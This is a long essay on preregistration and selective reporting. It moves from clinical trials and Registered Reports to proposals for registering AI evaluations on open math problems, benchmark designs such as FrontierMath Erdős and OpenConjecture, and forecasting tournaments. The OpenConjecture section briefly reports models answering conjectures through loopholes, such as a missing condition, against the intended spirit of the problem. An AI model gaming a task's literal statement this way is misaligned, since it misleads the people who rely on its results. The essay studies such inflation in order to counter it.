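Journal editors were the first to put real pressure on researchers to register trials. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling participants if they want to publish it in a member journal. The rule put no pressure on companies that were willing to leave failed trials unpublished.

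A US law of 2007 dealt with this gap by requiring the sponsors of certain trials to register them and submit the results to the register, whether or not a journal publishes them (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2026). The deadline is one year after the last measurement of the primary outcome, and a sponsor that misses it risks a fine of more than $10,000 a day (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2020). The government did not bring in a rule settling exactly which trials the law covers until 2017.

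### Antidepressant trials as filed and as published

The best measurement of selective reporting comes from a different register, kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It must state its methods in advance and later hand over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse themselves.

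In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) identified all 74 trials in the FDA's files that met their criteria and looked for matching articles in medical journals. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and involved 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
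|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials (94%) reported as positive. The true figure was 38 of 74 (51%). Unpublished trials explain only about half of this gap. If journals had published the same 51 trials but described each as the FDA had judged it, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The rest of the gap came from 11 unsuccessful trials that articles presented as successes. Nine of those articles left out the disappointing primary result, and two placed it below a better one.

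The drugs had a real benefit, but selective reporting exaggerated it. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and about a third larger, 0.41, in the journals.

Because both records cover the same trials, differences in the drugs or patients can't explain the gap. It shows that selective reporting distorted the literature, although Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the failures or journals had rejected them. The FDA had the full record, but doctors read journals, and for the eight older drugs the team had to get the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had requested them under freedom of information law.

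*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
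| Exaggeration | 32% | 21% |

Reporting improved after the rules of 2005 and 2007, but this comparison can't show that registration caused the improvement, because other things changed too. The newer trials, for example, were about three times as large.

The follow-up also lists each trial's number in a public register, if it had one. Of the 15 negative trials, eight had a number, and journals published all eight, though two of the articles were misleading. Journals published only one of the seven trials without a number. This is what one would expect if companies find it harder to withhold the results of a trial that the public knows about. However, five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so that drug's history could explain most of the pattern.

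### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, published before and after 2000, about when registration began. All had funding from the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

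None of the earlier researchers had registered their trials before publication, and all of the later ones had. Registration may have stopped researchers from presenting whichever outcome looked best, but because it arrived for every trial at the same point, the comparison can't separate its effect from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the explanation that the later trials compared drugs with stronger treatments, since the share using a placebo hardly changed. They state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

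The later trials themselves provide better evidence. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have presented at least those 12 trials (48%) as successes, close to the earlier 57%. This calculation applies two reporting rules to the same trials, so changes in medicine since 2000 don't affect it. Nobody knows how many of the researchers would have switched outcomes.

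### Switched outcomes and missing results

Registration can prevent this kind of switching only if someone compares the article with the register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. Of 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, on average more than five per trial.

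The figure of 58 overstates the problem, because a trial counted even if it left out only one secondary outcome. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that published primary outcomes differed from the registered ones in a median of 31% of trials. The switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where earlier researchers had checked its effect.

The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* suggested that interested readers could make the comparison themselves, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that a first plan can be poor, but the guidelines that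 Goldacre and colleagues applied let researchers change an outcome as long as they declare it.

Compliance with the 2007 law has also been poor. By September 2019, sponsors should have submitted results for 4,209 trials. DeVito and colleagues found that they had submitted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and for 63.8% when late submissions were included. Trials with a US government sponsor had the worst record, with 31.4% on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that some of the gaps came from poor administration rather than a wish to hide failures. The team estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no record that it had imposed any.

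The FDA (2026) reported in April that 29.6% of the trials the law very probably covers had no results in the register, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. That share may be an improvement on 2019, but the agency may not have counted the same kinds of trial. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight recipients and no fines.

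Outsiders could count these lapses only because the dated entries existed, so registration does expose selective reporting. It stops selective reporting only where someone compares the record with the report and can impose a penalty. The FDA meets both conditions when a company applies to sell a drug, so the company can't quietly switch outcomes. Journals can refuse an article, but the five in COMPare often failed to make the comparison or to act on it. The FDA can see which results are late but has rarely done more than send a reminder.

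### Registered Reports

Another approach, the Registered Report, removes the incentive to hide a failure. Scientists submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the scientists follow the plan. They can add analyses afterwards but must keep them separate from the planned ones. Binney and colleagues report that the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and that more than 300 journals now offer it.

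Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. Of the ordinary articles, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

Scientists choose which format to use, so the difference may partly reflect what they test. They might prefer a Registered Report for a risky idea, since they can publish even if it fails. Scheel and colleagues therefore call a reduction in bias only a "plausible factor". Unpublished negative results are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If they did, and 44% of hypotheses held up in both formats, journals would have published only about 3% of negative results. Scientists probably also tested different kinds of hypothesis in each format, or analysed their data flexibly until a negative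 result became positive.

Preregistration without the journal's promise seems to be associated with a smaller difference in the share of positive results. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons that pooled ordinary preregistered studies with Registered Reports. In the first, 64% of the pooled studies had positive results, compared with 79% of other studies. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. The samples differ too much to show how much difference the promise itself makes.

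*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the Registered Reports much more rigorous and no less novel or creative, which counts against some researchers' worry that committing to a plan makes for dull science.

First Proof already offers AI developers something similar to clinical trial registration. Before they run the test, its organisers decide to publish every system's grades, so a developer that enters can't withhold a bad score.

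### Preregistering AI experiments

Researchers have begun to propose similar rules for AI. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) call for mandatory preregistration and more publication of negative results, so that policymakers can tell solid findings from chance ones. They note that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions.

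Vaccaro, whose experiment on anchoring produced three contradictory results depending on the setup, has drafted a registration form for experiments on how AI agents behave. Most of the form could also be used for a test on open problems.

| Part of the form | Experiment on behaviour (Vaccaro) | Possible version for open problems |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model version and settings | The same, plus the harness |
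| Prompt | Full text, word for word | The same, plus any human hints |
| Scope | Every model and prompt to be tried | The list of problems, the attempts at each and the budget |
| Exclusions | What to do with refusals and garbled answers | What to do after a timeout or server error |
| Analysis | Main outcome, statistical test and threshold | What counts as solved, and who decides |
| History | Earlier prompts and models | Earlier attempts at the same problems |

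The main question about OpenAI's August results is how many problems the company tried. If it had completed the "scope" row by registering its list of problems before the run, readers would know whether it had tried 500.

The form also requires researchers to report results from everything they listed. Vaccaro points out that testing three models and reporting all three gives much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked. Researchers can still adapt if they register the rule beforehand, for example that they will switch to harder questions if a pilot run scores above 90%.

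Vaccaro rejects the objection that AI researchers can simply publish their code, because published code lets others rerun only the final version of an experiment and does not reveal the versions that the researchers tried and dropped.

Another objection is that compulsory registration would discourage unplanned discoveries. Levent Alpöge did not need a registered plan to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and it would be absurd to require one for every question put to a chatbot. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the work as exploratory. For AI achievements, developers could claim that a system solved a particular problem without having registered the attempt, but a developer that announces a success rate should be able to point to the list of problems it started with.

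An AI registration could be much quicker to check than a medical one. Goldacre and colleagues needed hours per trial because they had to match descriptions written in prose. If a developer registers a numbered list of problems and later publishes a file of results, a program can find any problems missing from the file in seconds, though someone must still judge whether the answers are right.

It is harder to see who would penalize a failure to register. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that publishers and reviewers would have to agree to a mandate. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors why they did not preregister, and funding agencies to consider making preregistration a condition of grants. These measures would reach academics, but OpenAI announced its August and October results itself, so no editor or funder could refuse them. Pressure on such a company would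 have to come from its customers or a regulator.

### Private rehearsals

The most serious objection is that a company can try a test in private before registering it. A drug company would struggle to do this, because a trial needs doctors and patients (about 150 patients was typical for the older antidepressants), and many people would know about it. An AI company can run the test in an afternoon without telling anyone. At June's prices, it could put ChatGPT 5.5 Pro through a test like First Proof's a hundred times for about $12,000.

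Horton and colleagues raised a version of this objection, doubting that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many setups without anyone noticing. Reanalysing published medical studies is also nearly free, yet scientists widely endorse PROSPERO, a register for that work.

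This is a good argument that AI research needs some restraint, but it does not show that registration would provide it. The record of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that scientists can endorse a register that changes little. Vaccaro's form guards against rehearsals by relying on researchers to disclose their pilot runs and to confirm that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier.

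How much a rehearsal distorts the result depends on why the system succeeds. Suppose a company privately tries 500 problems, solves ten, and then registers a test on only those ten. If the successes were luck, with a 2% chance on every problem, the system would solve an average of only 0.2 of the ten in the registered test, which would reveal its weakness. If the system can reliably solve those ten and none of the others, it will score 100%, even though it can solve only 2% of the original 500. Readers would trust that score more because the test was registered.

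### Outside logs and late release of problems

An outside body could deal with rehearsals by keeping the logs. A developer would send it a record of every run on research problems, numbered in sequence so that a deleted run would leave a gap. To protect trade secrets, the developer could send only a hash of each log and the basic figures, and the outside body could publish total problems, attempts and tokens. Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive their own complete logs. That helps others check the analysis, but researchers can still leave out runs they would rather not report.

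The outside body can count only the runs it knows about, and a company with its own computers could rehearse on a machine that it leaves out of the system. An auditor who compared the logs with the company's total computing use might detect a secret search through thousands of problems, but a $117 rehearsal would be too small to notice. Even so, the system would make deception riskier. At present a company can say nothing about its failures, but under this system it would have to give an outside body a false record, and its own staff would know.

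A more reliable method is to publish the problems only after each team has registered its model version, prompt, harness, budget and number of attempts. Teams can still practise on older problems, but they can't learn from this which of the new ones their systems can solve. First Proof's second batch came close to this method, since the teams handed over their code before seeing the problems.

The register should also keep the names of teams that drop out and show that they returned no result, just as ClinicalTrials.gov shows which trials are overdue. If a team could register, see the problems and withdraw without a record, the published scores would come only from teams that expected to do well.

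Late release requires a supply of new problems, and First Proof has managed only ten at a time. It also can't be used for famous open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, because organisers can't keep them secret until a developer has registered a plan to attempt them. A developer can always rehearse on public problems, but it gains much less from doing so if someone else chooses which ones go on the list.

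## Testing AI on a defined or random set of open problems

An outside tester can choose a list of public problems in advance, run every system on the whole list with the same budget, and count each problem a system doesn't solve as a failure. If the list is too long for that, the tester can draw a random sample from it and use the success rate on the sample to estimate the rate on the whole list.

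### The Erdős problems as a scoreboard

The list of problems that people most often use to test AI began as mathematician Thomas Bloom's notes. In early 2023 he started gathering Paul Erdős's problems because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Quanta Magazine reports that he put the first couple of hundred on a website for his own convenience and half expected nobody else to use it. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* later reported 1,179 conjectures there, from minor curiosities to central questions. By September 2026 there were 1,217, of which 652 remained unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

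Each problem has a number and a public status, so anyone could try a model on one and announce the result. By the end of 2025 many people were doing so. Bloom has criticised this use of his catalogue because the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much people have worked on them.

An "open" problem in the catalogue may also have a solution already. In October 2025 people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had only found existing papers that solved them. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). On his website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different ability from proving theorems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*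 dates the first autonomous AI solution that Terence Tao confirmed to January 4, 2026.

*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public record of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, includes failures and sorts the answers by what they achieved. A "technicality" addresses the literal statement but not the intended problem, "known" means the model reproduced an existing result, and only "accepted" means someone verified the answer. But the people making the attempts still chose which problems to try.

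Tsoukalas and colleagues removed that choice by running an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. People can still disagree about how many problems were solved, even when they know how many were attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously settled. For one of the others, it had proved two parts out of three, and for another, only a variant.

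### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 conjectures at $300 each

In September 2026 Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, turned part of the catalogue into a controlled test called FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose the 68 open conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

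Bloom admits that another mathematician would have chosen differently. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums), a favourite topic of his. He tried to ensure that solving one conjecture would not immediately settle another. The one exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the list includes a separate conjecture for each, so a model that found the answer could gain three points.

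Each system gets one attempt per conjecture and must prove or disprove it in Lean. It works without human help or internet access, but it has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. The attempt ends when the system succeeds, spends $300 or works for 72 hours. A checking program accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the statement on the list or its negation, so a system can't get credit for solving an easier version of the problem.

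GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. It proved problem 126 for $247 and disproved problem 74 for $218. Problem 126 is about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers, and problem 74 is about networks that are nearly colourable with two colours.

Astra nearly had a third success, disproving problem 1 in an attempt that went over the intended $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the test software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Attempts could therefore run well past $300, and the failed ones cost between $545 and $572. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest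 number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

This disproof cost $405 at the real prices, which exceeded the $300 budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. They could easily have justified counting such a celebrated result if they had not fixed the budget beforehand. The correction may be slightly unfair to Astra, which managed its spending using a display that showed about $140 left when the full $300 was already spent.

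### One model, two honest scores

Adamczewski and Bloom also made many less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts, including the official ones, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
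| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's score is therefore 3% or 7%, depending on the number of attempts and the budget. It solved 3% of the problems with one attempt and $300 per problem, and only this figure can be compared with the other four models' scores, because those models got no extra attempts. It solved 7% with extra attempts and total spending of over $220,000 instead of roughly $20,000. A developer that published only the 7% would more than double the reported score without improving the model.

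The cost per solution depends even more on which attempts the developer counts. It was about $10,000 in the official run and at least $44,000 over all the attempts. Counting only the cheapest success on each of the five problems, it was $317 ($1,586 in total). OpenAI left out failures in the same way when it priced its ten August results. Astra's 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, so nearly all of the $220,000 was spent on failures. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved.

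The larger budgets probably mattered at least as much as the repeated tries. Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so Astra might have failed on them under the official limit even with many tries. The attempts varied in too many ways to separate the effect of budget from that of repeated tries.

On the official scores alone, Astra's lead over any one of the other models could easily be luck. By the sign test, if two equally good models differed on only two problems, the same model would win both half the time. The extra attempts make the lead more credible, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. A model that reliable on them would have been very unlikely to miss both, as each of the other four models did.

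The scores may understate how much mathematics the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines derived a known theorem that the Lean library lacked.

### Seventeen solved by late October

By October 29, 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 25% total counts solutions by anyone at any cost, so it is not any model's score, and the page lists these solutions separately from the official runs.

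It is still good evidence of rapid progress. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began. The list also gives a partial outside check on OpenAI's release, for which the company chose its own 4,000 problems. OpenAI may have targeted Bloom's 68 problems, which had been public for five weeks, but it had no say in choosing them.

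On December 2, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems had recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. FrontierMath Erdős has no human entrants, but mathematicians' past work on its 68 problems allows a rough comparison. They had given most of the problems a great deal of attention over several decades, and all 68 were still open in August.

Published solutions make later scores harder to interpret, because future models may train on them. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but it tends to remove the problems that are easiest for AI first. Removing the 17 would leave only 51, and a model much better than September's Astra could still score close to zero on them.

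### FrontierMath: Open Problems

In Epoch AI's other test on unsolved problems, each solution is hard to find, but a custom program called a verifier can check it without using Lean. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly check a proposed polynomial, but no known search method could find one. This format favours concrete constructions over general theorems.

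Epoch AI's test opened in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. Its launch announcement, *FrontierMath*, calls it "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". Mathematicians place each problem in one of four tiers before anyone has solved it, so neither developers nor sceptics can exaggerate or belittle its importance afterwards.

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
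|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | An answer to a question at least ten years old that two or more independent teams have worked on |
| Solid result | Work that a strong researcher would be happy to produce regularly |
| Major advance | News for a typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory |
| Breakthrough | News for a typical mathematician in any area |

The announcement also lists circumstances that would make a success less impressive, such as a person supplying the main idea, an overlooked paper already containing most of the solution, or a company using a supercomputer to run a huge search.

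Epoch AI later decided that some problems solved by AI had been rated too highly. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports a solution to a moderately interesting problem about hypergraphs, which the problem's contributor had failed to solve in several attempts since 2019. In July Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it did not consider it notable enough. The change log on the main page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows that another problem was removed in March for a similar reason, and that problem also had an AI-generated solution. Both decisions may be right, but if the organisers check the importance of problems more closely when AI has solved them, the record will understate what AI can do.

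Credit has been just as hard to settle. In August, a team working with AI solved the M₂₃ problem, which was in the "major advance" tier. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human because the team could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places), though three people had worked with Claude to produce it. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. The January announcement had mentioned the possibility of such collaborations but said only that someone would have to assess who did what.

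Epoch AI hopes the list will serve as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics, but the list doesn't produce a success rate for any system. The organisers retire each solved problem, because later systems could look up the answer. They also think that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would fail on those.

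Failures are also less visible than in FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI typically runs the leading companies' main new models four times on each problem. Since June, its website has not shown the failed attempts, so readers can see that a problem is still unsolved but not how many attempts have failed. OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, so it can test its own answers in private. Under the terms announced in January, buyers must report any answer that a verifier accepts, but the announcement mentions no duty to report rejected answers.

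### OpenConjecture: 200 conjectures drawn at random

In their October 2026 study, Jenne and colleagues wanted to know how AI performs on the conjectures that mathematicians ordinarily publish, so they drew some at random rather than looking for important ones.

Their software extracted 3,738 conjectures, mostly from papers posted since February, and an AI model labelled 3,030 of them as open. The team removed 769 whose papers fell outside the intended group, and a stronger model rejected another 337 as not really open, leaving 1,924. Jenne and colleagues then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, which kept the few papers with more than ten conjectures from dominating the sample.

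Three OpenAI models attempted the conjectures in turn. Each one that a model left unresolved went to the next, along with the earlier attempts.

| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 55 | |

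The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (62.5%). If the median costs are typical, the exercise cost about $400, not much more than one attempt at one problem in FrontierMath Erdős.

As Jenne and colleagues warn, the 62.5% is not a success rate, because no expert checked the answers. Instead, a fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer reviewed it. These reviews accepted 84% of the answers, or about 105, but such a reviewer may repeat the original mistake.

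Some answers were also correct only in a narrow sense. Reviewers classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. They thought the mathematicians had plausibly meant to exclude many of the counterexamples. One answer seemed to exploit a missing condition in a geometry conjecture. The prompts had told the models to follow the spirit the authors intended, but they still gave such answers.

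Nine of the proofs settled conjectures that someone had already resolved in a later paper or a revised version of the original, though in three cases the model gave its own argument. The filters had missed these earlier results, much as Bloom's catalogue had listed solved problems as open. Reviewers accepted all six counterexamples from GPT-6 Astra Pro and judged that five required a non-obvious choice.

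### What random sampling gains and loses

Random sampling prevents anyone from favouring a system by picking problems that suit it, and the result applies to the whole sampling frame with a known margin of error. If all 105 accepted answers were right, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate on the 1,924 conjectures would be roughly 46% to 59%. This margin covers only sampling error, so a larger sample would narrow it but would not show how many answers are wrong or irrelevant.

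The result also depends heavily on which problems are in the pool being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures with up to $300 for each, but it proposed answers to 82 of the 200 randomly chosen conjectures at about a dollar each. The Lean requirement and the lack of expert checking explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Bloom picked problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, while some conjectures in recent papers may never have had a serious attempt. Both kinds are called open problems, so a success rate means little unless the developer says which kind it tested.

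For most purposes the best design would combine expert judgement with a random draw. Experts could screen a random sample before any model was tested on it, discard conjectures that were badly worded or already settled, and rate the rest for difficulty. The tester would then report a separate success rate for each difficulty level. Because the experts would discard problems before there were any results, they couldn't use the results to favour a system.

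Experts could check a random subset of the answers instead of all of them. Suppose they examined 30 of the 125 proposed answers and found that 12 properly settled the intended conjecture. They would then estimate that 40% of the 125 answers did so, which is 50 conjectures, or a quarter of the original sample. Reviewing 30 answers is manageable, since First Proof's referees reviewed 39 in two days.

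Epoch AI wrote in January that its ideal would be a random sample of all unsolved mathematical problems. No complete list of these problems exists, so someone must choose which ones to sample from. Jenne and colleagues used recent papers, which leave out older problems that nobody has restated lately. Bloom's catalogue leaves out most fields that did not interest Erdős.

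## Forecasting tournaments and predictions made before the result

Some of the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues drew at random already had answers in print, which an AI system could have found or seen in training. A question about next month's inflation figure avoids this problem because the answer doesn't exist yet, so nobody can leak it and no model can have memorised it. On this view, future events provide the most secure test answers, safer even than CASP's unpublished protein structures, which a laboratory could leak. A dated forecast is also a preregistered claim, since it states an event, a deadline and a probability that anyone can later compare with what happened.

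Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting. In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. They couldn't all be right, but a pundit who writes that war "could" break out can't be proved wrong. Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities, which he could score.

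### From question to score

A tournament's organisers first have to word each question so that people will agree on the answer. For example, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a share sale with the US financial regulator before March 15, 2026. A vaguer question, such as "Will OpenAI go public soon?", would have led to disputes over the answer. The resolution rules state what counts as a yes and usually which source decides it. Forecasters enter their probabilities before a deadline, and the organisers "resolve" the question when the outcome is known.

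Someone who forecasts on the last day knows more than someone who forecast a month earlier. To account for this, organisers can score everyone's forecast as it stood at one fixed moment, or average each person's score over the whole time the question was open.

The simplest common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% on an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the 80% forecast scores 0.64.

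One result can't show that a forecast of 80% was wrong, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Forecasters therefore need a score that covers many questions and includes every forecast they made. Suppose a pundit gives 90% to each of 20 events and 12 of them happen. The pundit can advertise only the 12 that happened, each with a Brier score of 0.01. The average over all 20 is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

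A score also means little without a comparison. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Tournaments deal with this by giving rival forecasters the same questions.

### Why an honest probability scores best

A scoring rule is called "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. Some obvious rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the correct answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, but an answer of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

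The Brier score doesn't. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, 0.20 if they report 100% and 0.25 if they report 50%. A company that made its system sound more confident than it was would therefore expect a higher, and so worse, score.

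A proper scoring rule doesn't stop forecasters from skipping questions. If a tournament ranked people by their average Brier score, they could improve their rank by answering only easy questions. Metaculus instead compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question, gives zero for an unanswered question and ranks people by their total. An easy question then earns little, because everybody gets it right. Forecasters can still skip questions where they expect to do worse than average, but they get no points for them.

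### The intelligence agencies' tournament of 2011–2015

The largest trial of Tetlock's approach was a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Five academic teams forecast the same world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone. IARPA wrote the questions and collected forecasts every day, so no team could choose a convenient topic or withhold a bad prediction.

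The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and combined their forecasts. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that the project beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Tetlock was describing his own project, but IARPA had set the questions. The book also reports that the project beat intelligence analysts who had classified information. This comparison is less reliable because the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways.

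The project also risked a form of cherry-picking when, after the first year, it named the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". Among 2,800 people some will do very well by luck, just as a weak AI system will solve some problem if its maker tries it on enough of them. But the superforecasters extended their lead on the second year's questions, whereas they would have fallen back to the average if their first-year ranking had been pure luck. In a typical year about 70% of them kept their place in the top group. Some of the improvement probably came from working in teams, which the project arranged after selecting them.

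### AI systems in the Metaculus Cup

Earlier studies of AI forecasting used fixed sets of questions whose outcomes were already known, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). This is convenient but allows contamination. Epoch AI considers contamination during training impossible if the events have not happened yet.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer new questions each week. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) records that as late as August 20, one bot was first but people were second and third. A year earlier, de Neufville,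 who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Even in a contest with public rankings, a developer can choose the comparison group that makes its result look better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup. That put it in the top 3% when compared with all 1,130 human entrants, but many of them had answered only a few questions. Compared with the 54 who took part most fully, 33rd was in the lower half.

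### Professionals against bots, and what a point means

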